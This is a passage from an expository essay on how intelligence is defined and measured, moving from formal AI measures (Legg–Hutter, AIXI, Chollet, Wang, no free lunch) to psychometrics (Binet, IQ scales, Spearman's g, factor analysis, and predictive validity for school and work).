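- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.
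- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence, which is the sum of its weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate.

Legg and Hutter use rewards in place of instructions, as animal trainers do. Nobody can explain a task to a rat, so trainers reward the behaviour they want. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

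The weights are unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to one. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests already reward this principle. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

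The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. One that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it earns reward in one complicated environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that remembers which actions earned reward, and usually repeats them, scores higher than Deep Blue. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment it might be in, weights each by simplicity and by how well it fits the agent's experience, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

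Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't depend on how an agent achieves its reward, and they write that they "simply do not care" whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of stored answers, like the one Maudlin describes. They call the definition "in no way anthropocentric". They admit they don't know how a human would score, and suggest the score might not be very high compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. That possibility is awkward under Wang's version of the similarity test, which requires a definition to fit an average person.

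### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A chess environment takes one short line in a language with a built-in command for chess, but pages in a language without one. So the weights also depend on the language, and the ranking of two agents can change with it.

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and agent B does the reverse. In one language the environments take programs of 2 and 5 bits, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/32. A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/32 = 0.231, and B scores 0.2/4 + 0.9/32 = 0.078. In a language that swaps the two lengths, A scores 0.078 and B scores 0.231.

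| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with lengths 2 and 5 | Score with lengths 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.078 | 0.231 |

The choice of programming language can greatly change the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. A translator program can convert one language into another, so switching languages lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the length of the translator. Mathematicians often treat this difference as harmless, and 100 extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a book. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, the length is an exponent, so 100 extra bits can shrink a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a change of language could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines,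 as long as the languages were simple.

Hutter later helped show how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever. In a language that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0, and an agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. They similarly find a language in which an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. They conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

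Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment, unless the two earn exactly the same in all of them. For any agent, someone can construct an environment that rewards what it does and punishes its rival. So whenever two agents have different scores, some choice of language reverses their order.

Contrived languages like these are hard to rule out. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but no one has a satisfactory account of what makes a language natural. Markus Müller tried to find one by ranking languages according to how easily other languages can simulate them, but the mathematics turned out to have no solution. Accepting only languages with a short translator to some reference language would require someone to choose the reference language, and it wouldn't give much protection. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, with its tolerance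 set at one in a thousand, ordinary programs grow by only about ten bits in the rigged language.

A poorly chosen language can do more lasting harm to an agent than to a program that only predicts a sequence. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, the predictor makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers. An agent has no such guarantee. If it starts out convinced that opening a certain door would be a catastrophe, it will never open the door and never learn otherwise.

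Other critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, yet performance in the few that don't almost completely determines the score. Its alternative way of comparing agents is even harder to compute.

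Legg and Hutter's measure cannot be computed exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. Finding that program with certainty would require knowing which shorter programs eventually stop, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. Legg and Hutter reply that their measure is a definition, which a test can approximate. Similarly, statisticians test a sequence for randomness by checking it for many kinds of patterns, though no finite set of checks can prove that it has none.

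Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe building a practical test as "not straightforward". A test has to run on a computer, so its designer must choose a programming language. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already built a narrower test on related ideas, using a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time. The test consists of letter puzzles such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m, and people who took it got plausible results.

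Legg and Hutter keep human tasks and human scores out of their definition, but they need a human judgement about which programming languages are reasonable. Although this relies on human judgement less than a list of human tasks would, the choice of language can still determine which of two agents ranks as more intelligent.

### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a definition that deliberately includes people. He begins *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by arguing that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge or supplying more data. If an engineer works out how to solve one kind of IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the intelligence involved is the engineer's. A program that stores enough positions from a video game, and responds to each new position as it would to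 the most similar stored one, can play as well as its developers want without any ability to handle a different game.

His example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of simulated play. It could only play a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

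Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". Roughly, a system's score on each task is

value of the task × skill reached × difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, so repeating a lesson it has already absorbed doesn't count against it. Difficulty measures how far the solution differs from the simplest rule that worked in training, after allowing for what the developers built in.

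Suppose two systems learn a new card game, and both reach a skill of 0.8. The difficulty is 0.5, the value is 1, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3 and scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.0. The second needs experience of 0.7 and scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. A test of skill alone would rank them equal. Deep Blue would score close to zero at chess, because its programmers had built in the solution before its first game.

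The difficulty term sets Chollet apart from Legg and Hutter. In one of his examples, a learner sees that the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if the number is positive", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future can require a learner to keep information that the simplest explanation of the past leaves out. However, he also measures everything by the length of shortest programs, so his score can't be computed exactly and it too depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters less here because he divides one length by another, and the fixed number of bits that a change of language can add makes little difference when the programs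 are long.

Chollet's definition still relies on humans to set the range of tasks, the value of each task and the prior knowledge a test should assume. Nothing can learn from examples without some assumptions about them, so a fair comparison of a person with a machine requires both to start with similar ones. He takes his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology which holds that infants already expect the world to contain objects that persist, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. He argues that a test should assume only these, which excludes language and even learned symbols such as arrows. He designed a set of puzzles on this principle, now in its third version, ARC-AGI-3.

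Chollet thinks the range of tasks has to be human because human ability is itself specialised. He compares it to physical fitness. Fit people do well on many physical tests, but none of them could survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. He thinks a scale for all possible minds makes no sense, and writes that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary".

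Chollet's definition suits infants, who learn fast but can do little else, and who fail every definition based on tasks. It suits some adults less well. A retired judge may learn new things slowly and still give excellent advice on a hard case, and most people would call that intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, makes the general objection that although efficient learning is clearly a manifestation of intelligence, it is doubtful that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet would probably not mind, since he says his definition isn't the "one true" definition and is only meant to guide research.

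### Adapting with too little

Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the tasks it faces. Under this definition, the system must be finite, so it has to ration its memory and processing power. It must work in real time, where new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It must also be open, meaning it can't refuse a task because the content is unfamiliar.

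A pocket calculator never meets these conditions, since it has a complete method for every sum it accepts and enough time to carry it out. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in machines. Fixed ability is often the better choice, because it is simpler and faster in a stable environment, and adaptation doesn't help in a completely chaotic one. Intelligence is useful when the environment changes but the past is still some guide.

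Wang defines adaptation as an attempt, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its experience is adaptive even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse. Legg and Hutter agree that an intelligent choice can turn out badly, but they reward success on average, while Wang doesn't score success at all.

Legg and Hutter disagree with Wang most sharply over resources. They consider limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Wang answers that every intelligence test has a time limit, and that people don't usually regard checking every possibility and picking the best as an intelligent way to solve a problem. AIXI does that, so it isn't intelligent at all by Wang's definition, although it is the most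 intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's. Both sides can appeal to the ordinary use of the word. The rat example suggests that people ignore resources when the results are equal, but if two students get the same mark on an exam, the one who finished in half the time usually seems cleverer.

Of the definitions so far, Wang's depends least on people. It mentions no human tasks, standards or innate knowledge, and Wang argues that it covers animals, groups and aliens. But Wang arrived at it by taking the human mind as "the most typical example" of intelligence, and its two conditions describe the situation people are always in.

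This makes Wang's definition less exact. Wang says that one system is more intelligent than another if it can acquire knowledge in more forms, reorganise it in more complicated ways or adapt more efficiently, but doesn't say how to weigh these against one another. It is also unclear how to classify an agent such as Astra, because Wang doesn't specify how long an adaptation has to last. A language model adapts to what happens during a task, but its network normally stays fixed until its developers update it.

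### Newer proposals

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) defines a system's "intelligence density" as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its full description. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 ÷ 700, or about 0.01. Larger tables have lower densities because they have to store every answer, and a table with 10,000 entries has a density of about 0.0002. A program for long multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers are, so its density rises without limit. Choi says that such a system "knows" multiplication, while the table has only memorised it.

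By Carnap's tests, this definition is a mixed success. It is very simple, and it is fruitful because it clearly separates memorising from generalising. It gives the enormous table of replies to every 100-word message a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition would have to score that table by its performance.

Choi's definition has more trouble with the similarity test. It counts a short program that multiplies numbers of any length as intelligent without limit in its domain, though most people would say the program isn't intelligent at all. A person who knows the same method scores much lower at any given size of number, because a brain takes far more bits to describe than the program. Choi accepts that the density depends on the domain and the level of description the user chooses, and thinks this correctly reflects what intelligence is. But this means that people choose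 what counts as an output.

Joseph Chen, who did not co-write the *Nature* paper, is more concerned with ordinary use. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing in "she is more intelligent than he" as in a comparison of two AI agents. After applying Carnap's tests to six existing definitions, Chen prefers the ability to predict the future accurately, and adds the ability to benefit from those predictions. The addition fills a gap, since a gambler who predicts every race but never bets seems to lack part of intelligence. But "benefit" is vaguer than "predict". Someone who predicts an earthquake and stays behind to rescue others may gain nothing for themselves, and deciding whether they benefited requires a standard for what is good for them.

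*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more things that fit it. The test is whether a chosen panel of judges, human or automated, can tell the new examples from the originals. Ng concludes that companies producing goods under one brand and species producing offspring both express intelligence. By the same definition, a photocopier that made perfect copies would be perfectly intelligent about any picture, since no judge could tell its copies from the originals. The definition still depends on people through the choice of judges and of concepts, which Ng says usually spread because they meet human needs.

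### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorem, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, seems to rule out any universal ranking of agents. It states that any two methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The same is true of prediction. Suppose one forecaster always says that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's, and another always says that it will be the opposite. Averaged over all the possible ways two days of weather could go, they are right equally often.

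| Today, then tomorrow | "Same as today" | "Opposite of today" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, sunny | Right | Wrong |
| Sunny, rainy | Wrong | Right |
| Rainy, sunny | Wrong | Right |
| Rainy, rainy | Right | Wrong |

Each forecaster is right in two of the four possible worlds, so neither is better if all four are equally likely. If the weather tends to persist, and the first and last rows each have a probability of 40%, the first forecaster is right 80% of the time and the second 20%, a difference due entirely to the climate.

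The no free lunch theorem depends on giving every problem the same weight. Legg and Hutter answer that it doesn't apply to them, because they give simple environments more weight. They are right, but this means that one agent is better than another only because of the weights, which depend on the choice of programming language. Chollet instead concludes that people learn well because their innate assumptions suit the world they live in.

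### Is human intelligence general?

The theorem came up again in a dispute between two of the best-known people in AI. One of them, Yann LeCun, is a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. He co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. According to the paper, people are good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. Because ordinary computers now play much better, the paper concludes that Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

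Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already replied to LeCun in a December 2025 post, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis argued that the human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and is "in fact extremely general". They respond that people have neither universal nor general intelligence in these senses. Even if a brain with unlimited resources could learn anything, real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

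Hassabis's standard for generality is low. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program that exists, including any learning program, so this kind of generality doesn't distinguish a brain from an old computer. But the "tiny sliver" argument isn't convincing either. Suppose a problem consists of learning the right yes-or-no response to every combination of answers to thirty yes-or-no questions. There are about a billion combinations, so there are 2 to the power of about a billion possible problems. Almost all of them have no pattern, and the only way to learn one is to memorise about a billion responses. People can't do this, but that doesn't make their intelligence narrow. The argument counts all problems equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem does, and neither side has reason to accept that as a description of the world.

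Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "general". Chollet says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms. It isn't a contradiction in everyday English, where a general store doesn't sell everything and a general practitioner doesn't perform heart surgery.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each, so a specialist should always outperform it. This is true if the system divides its energy equally. If it spends half on the most important task, a quarter on the next and so on, every task gets something and the important ones get a lot. Tasks also overlap, and what a system learns about grammar in one language helps it with others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help one another,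 but reply that unrelated ones can interfere. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is good evidence for specialisation in that field, but current language models are evidence that a single system can also cover a great deal.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. They reject Chollet's advice to benchmark progress against human intelligence, and complain that most definitions of AGI centre on people.

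Their own definition still refers to people. The first half takes both its list of tasks and its standard of success from humans. It is the "every task" reading with "can learn to do" in place of "can do". The second half includes tasks beyond human abilities, but only those with "utility". They don't define that term, though they mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards, both of which are human. Only the measure of learning speed doesn't mention people, and no one can apply it without a list of tasks.

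The new definition also does badly by one of their own criteria. They reject OpenAI's definition as impossible to assess because it would require benchmarks for an ever-growing set of tasks. But to confirm that a system can learn to exceed humans at *any* human task, a tester would have to teach the system every task in that same set and then test it. A single system that passed would also be as general as most people expect AGI to be, which is hard to reconcile with their slogan that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold the laundry.

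## The case for measuring intelligence with one number

Legg, Hutter and Chollet each started with a definition of intelligence and then looked for a test to match it. Psychologists mostly did the reverse. They had usable tests by 1905, long before they came close to agreeing on a definition, and they have argued ever since about what the results show.

Defenders of a single score claim that people's results on very different mental tests correlate strongly enough for one number to capture much of the information, and that this number predicts success at school and work. They don't claim that people have only one mental ability. By intelligence they usually mean something like the capacity to reason, plan, solve problems and learn quickly, which is how *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* describes cognitive ability.

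### From Binet's scale to the modern IQ

The French psychologist Alfred Binet needed a way to choose children for the special classes that schools were about to open for those who could not keep up. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) complained that physicians listened to the parents and scarcely looked at the child. Some parents had reason to mislead physicians because they wanted to keep their child in the regular school, and others because they wanted a place in an institution with free board and lodging.

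So Binet assembled a series of short tests in order of difficulty. In the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's head and eyes follow it. In another, the child has to tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood by sight. The examination took at most twenty minutes. It involved no reading or writing because Binet wanted to separate intelligence from schooling. He considered judgment the core of intelligence, well ahead of memory or sharp senses, and cited Helen Keller as a deaf and blind person who was clearly very intelligent.

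Binet denied that his scale measured intelligence in the strict sense, because intellectual qualities "are not superposable". Two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, but two children who reason like six-year-olds don't add up to one who reasons like a twelve-year-old. He called the scale a classification, which for practical purposes was as good as a measure. It described a child's present state, and he declined to predict the child's future from it. (Others were less careful, which is part of the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's case against IQ.)

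By 1908 Binet and his collaborator Théodore Simon had matched the levels of the scale to the ages at which children normally reach them, according to DicoPolHiS, an online dictionary of the history of health. This gave each child a mental age. Psychologists later divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100 to get the intelligence quotient, or IQ. A ten-year-old who does as well as the average twelve-year-old has an IQ of 12 ÷ 10 × 100 = 120. With this formula, a score 20% above 100 meant a mental age 20% above the child's actual age, not 20% more intelligence. The formula fails for adults because test scores stop rising in the teens. US Army psychologists put the average adult's mental age at about fourteen, so an average forty-year-old would have an IQ of about 35.

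Modern tests therefore drop the division and compare people with others of about their own age. The publisher gives the test to a large reference group and calculates the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Suppose the average is 50 marks and the standard deviation is 12. Someone with 66 marks is 16 marks above average, which is 1.33 standard deviations. Multiplying by 15 and adding 100 gives an IQ of 120.

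IQ's average of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions, and percentages depend on them, just as percentage differences in temperature depend on whether you use Celsius or Fahrenheit. On a scale with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, which some examination boards use, a person with an IQ of 120 would score 633 and be 27% above average instead of 20%. If scores follow a bell curve, that person did better than about 91% of the reference group on either scale.

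Equal steps in IQ don't correspond to equal steps in rank, either. Going from 100 to 120 moves a person past 41% of the population, but going from 120 to 140 moves them past only another 9%. We can't tell from the scores whether the two steps are equal amounts of intelligence. The newsletter Notes from the Circus compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard as corundum. This is a fair criticism of reading IQ as an amount, but a ranking is enough for Binet's purpose.

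### What the tests test

Intelligence tests became widely known in the United States after the army gave them to recruits in the First World War. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned readers of *The New Republic* not to think of the tests as measures like a foot rule or a pair of scales. He argued that people know how to isolate length and weight, whether in soldiers, bricks or molecules.

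The next year, the psychologist Edwin Boring published *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* in the same magazine. It contains the most famous sentence about the tests: "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring called this definition narrow and offered it as a starting point, to use "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He also regretted that psychologists hadn't chosen a more technical word. His definition is an operational one, of the milder kind that psychologists kept after Bridgman. Critics often quote the sentence as a confession that the testers had no idea what they were measuring, but its meaning in context is more modest.

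Boring started from evidence that people's scores barely change when they repeat a test, that a different test puts them in roughly the same order, and that children tend to keep their rank as they grow. He saw no contradiction in the army having competent surgeons who scored low, because their skill was a special ability that the tests did not measure. He compared intelligence to power in physics, which is the amount of work done in a given time, and a special ability to a machine that uses the power for some purpose. He wrote that "it is folly to bet one's fortune on the power, forgetting the machine".

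### Spearman's finding

The English psychologist Charles Spearman originated the idea that different abilities draw on something common. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he examined children's performance in school subjects and simple tests. Children who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even those with little in common. In an example from *High-performing teams*, a pupil with high marks in botany would probably also have high marks in mathematics, music and languages.

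Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Time spent on music leaves less time for mathematics, so one might have expected some talents to develop at the expense of others and the scores to correlate negatively.

Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", which psychologists now call the general factor, or g. On his account, each test score reflects both g and an ability specific to that test. Adding up scores from many tests tends to cancel out the specific abilities and leave g, which is why psychologists use a battery of tests.

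### Four tests and one component

A small example shows how a battery of tests can produce a single number. Suppose many people take two verbal tests and two arithmetic tests, and that scores correlate at 0.8 between tests of the same kind and at 0.5 between tests of different kinds.

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Addition | Fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
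| Addition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fractions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

A statistician first standardises each test by expressing each score as a number of standard deviations above or below average. Each test then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the four variances add up to 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that has the largest possible variance when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Without that limit, anyone could raise the variance just by using bigger weights.

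Here the best weights are ½ for every test. To get the variance of the weighted sum, we multiply each number in the table by the weights for its row and column, then add the results. The sixteen numbers add up to 11.2, and each is multiplied by ½ × ½ = ¼, so the variance is 2.8, or 70% of the total variance of 4. The same calculation gives the variances of the other components.

| Component | Weights (vocabulary, reading, addition, fractions) | Variance | Share of total |
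|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 2.8 | 70% |
| Verbal minus arithmetical | ½, ½, −½, −½ | 0.8 | 20% |
| Vocabulary minus reading | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Addition minus fractions | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 0.2 | 5% |

Each of the four tests correlates with the overall component at 0.84, a figure called the test's loading. Researchers turn the component into an IQ-like score by standardising it, multiplying by 15 and adding 100, as *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* does with several batteries. Someone one standard deviation above average on all four tests would score 118, compared with 115 on any one test, because doing well on all four is rarer than doing well on one.

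No other weighted sum reproduces the four scores as well, so this is the best choice if only one number can be kept per person. It leaves out the other 30%. Someone 15 points above average on both verbal tests and 15 points below on both arithmetical tests gets exactly 100, and so does someone with the opposite profile or someone average at everything. An employer hiring a proofreader or a bookkeeper would want to tell these three people apart. If scores follow a bell curve with these correlations, about one person in four has verbal and arithmetical averages at least 15 points apart, and about one in forty has a gap of 30 points or more. Statisticians can also describe the same data without an overall component by choosing other axes, which they call rotation, and Gould's objection relies on this.

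Factor analysis, a related family of methods, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. One model that fits the table divides the variance of every score into three independent parts: 50% shared by all four tests, 30% shared only by tests of the same kind, and 20% specific to that test. Tests of different kinds share only the general 50% and so correlate at 0.5, while tests of the same kind share another 30% and correlate at 0.8. The general factor accounts for 50% of the variance, compared with 70% for the principal component, because the principal component also includes some of the variance that isn't common to all four tests.

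Testers want variety because, in this model, the general part makes up more of the variance in the total score when a battery has more kinds of test. Its share is 71% for the four tests, and would be 93% for a battery with ten kinds of test and two tests of each kind, with the same correlations. Adding more tests of a kind already in the battery raises the share much less.

### Do different batteries find the same factor?

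The positive manifold is one of the best-replicated findings in psychology. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* reports that researchers have found it many times across cultures and populations, though the paper questions how psychologists interpret it. The general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used four tests and more than 27,000 participants. The first principal component accounted for 55% of the variance and the general factor for 40%, a similar gap to the one in the example above.

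A sceptic could still suspect that each battery produces its own general factor, depending on which tests its designers included. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) addresses this objection. Earlier researchers had shown only that different statistical methods yield nearly the same g from the same set of tests. This proves little, because any two sums of the same positively correlated tests will nearly agree if all the weights are positive.

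"Just One g" (2004) compared three test batteries that separate teams had built with different ideas about mental ability. The participants were 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their spouses and relatives, who spent a week taking tests in Minnesota. The batteries had 42 tests between them, from proverbs and mental arithmetic to rotating shapes and tracing a path through dots. The general factors from the three batteries correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

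*Still just 1 g* (2008) describes a replication with 500 Dutch seamen and five test batteries, which included few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. The correlations between the batteries' general factors were all at least 0.95, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest was 0.77. That test has only four tasks, all similar puzzles. Lower correlations are expected under the model above, where a total from four tests of one kind would correlate at only 0.77 with the general part, though the exact match with the Dutch figure is luck.

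These results are strong, with two qualifications. First, the correlations are between estimated factors, from which the statistical model has removed measurement error and anything specific to single tests, so people's actual scores on two batteries agree less closely. Second, all the batteries come from psychologists with broadly similar ideas about which tasks are mental. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgment because they did not consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability, and skipped tests of originality and drawing to save time. They showed that the general factor hardly depends on which of the usual tests a researcher picks, but not that a battery including music, tact and carpentry would produce the same factor. Agreement between batteries also doesn't settle the separate dispute over whether g has a single cause.

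### Predicting school and work

Besides checking whether tests agree, psychologists judge construct validity mainly by how well a test predicts a later or separate outcome. They call the correlation between the two the test's predictive validity. The usual way to interpret a correlation is to square it, which gives the share of the variance that the two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.6 means they share 36%. Boring instead read a correlation of 0.6 as meaning that an ability was 60% intelligence. Another way to interpret a correlation is to ask how often someone in the top half on the test is also in the top half on the outcome. With no correlation, this happens 50% of the time.

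The link with schooling is the strongest. Kaufman et al. (2012) compared general factors from tests of cognitive ability with those from tests of school achievement, in large samples of children and teenagers. The two correlated at 0.83 on average. The correlation is high partly because Binet and his successors designed cognitive tests for schools and kept the ones that worked there, and because both factors come from tests. Schooling may also affect scores on cognitive tests.

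Job performance is a more independent check, and estimates of its correlation with test scores have fallen a good deal. For over two decades psychologists cited a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. That figure was based on several hundred studies by the US Employment Service, which found an average correlation of 0.28. Supervisors' ratings of workers are unreliable, which hides part of any real relationship, and correcting for this raised the figure to 0.36. Hunter then corrected for restriction of range, which raised it to 0.51.

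When an employer hires only people with high test scores, the scores seem to matter less among the staff than they would among all applicants, just as height seems to matter less in basketball if one looks only at professionals. This effect is called restriction of range. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, pointed out that the employers in these studies had not used the test to hire anyone. A correction as large as Hunter's would make sense only if the hiring method they did use had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the test. The highest correlation the researchers could find for common hiring methods was about 0.5. They dropped the correction, added other studies and estimated the correlation between test scores and job performance at 0.31. They also admitted that they had used the old approach themselves and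 taught it to their students.

On the new figures, structured interviews (0.42) and job knowledge tests (0.40) predict job performance better than cognitive tests do. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) gives an even lower estimate for cognitive tests. Across 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total, the average correlation is 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

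Cucina and Hayes dispute the revision in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, arguing that the problem lies in the supervisors' ratings. Cognitive tests predict performance much better when researchers have people carry out parts of the job and score the results. In one set of older studies, the tests correlated 0.49 with these hands-on scores and 0.27 with ratings. Cucina and Hayes also note that reasoning tests correlated 0.27 with handgun accuracy in data on nearly 15,000 people. If the revision were right, reasoning would matter more for hitting a stationary target than for doing a job.

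| Outcome | Estimate from | Correlation | Variance in common | Chance that someone in the top half on the test is in the top half on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General school achievement | Kaufman et al. | 0.83 | 69% | 81% |
| Job performance, supervisors' ratings | Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Job performance, hands-on tests | Cucina and Hayes | 0.49 | 24% | 66% |
| Job performance, supervisors' ratings | Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
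| Job performance, this century | *A Contemporary Look* | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

Both sides could be right. Cognitive tests may be fairly good at predicting how well people *can* do a task, but much worse at predicting how they work from day to day or how their boss sees them. Supervisors may be poor judges, but reliability and willingness to help colleagues are also part of the job, and a hands-on test misses them. The dispute continues, and in September 2025 Cucina and Hayes published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* with four other researchers. For now, the best estimate of the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings seems to be about 0.2 to 0.3, which is useful to a company that hires thousands of people but too weak to predict much about any one applicant.

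A test with a low correlation also has to be compared with the methods that would replace it. *On the usefulness of testing intelligence* (2025) argues that replacing standardised tests with purely unstandardised methods makes clinical and educational decisions more subjective and prone to error. Binet gave much the same reason for not relying on parents and physicians. The 2025 paper recommends using test scores alongside other information.

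### Carroll's hierarchy

People can accept a general factor and still think other abilities are worth measuring. In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published a synthesis of hundreds of data sets from decades of research. *Giftedness* summarises the result as a hierarchy with three levels. General intelligence is at the top, above eight broad abilities that include reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, memory, visual perception and speed. At the bottom are more than 70 specific abilities, such as verbal reasoning and short-term memory.

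In the four-test example, the 50% that all the tests share corresponds to the top level, the 30% that tests of one kind share corresponds to a broad ability, and much of the remaining 20% corresponds to specific skills. The person who is good with words and poor with numbers has an average general score and an uneven profile, and a psychologist would report both. Tests with higher loadings on g generally predict school and work outcomes better, but *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that what remains after removing g also has predictive value.

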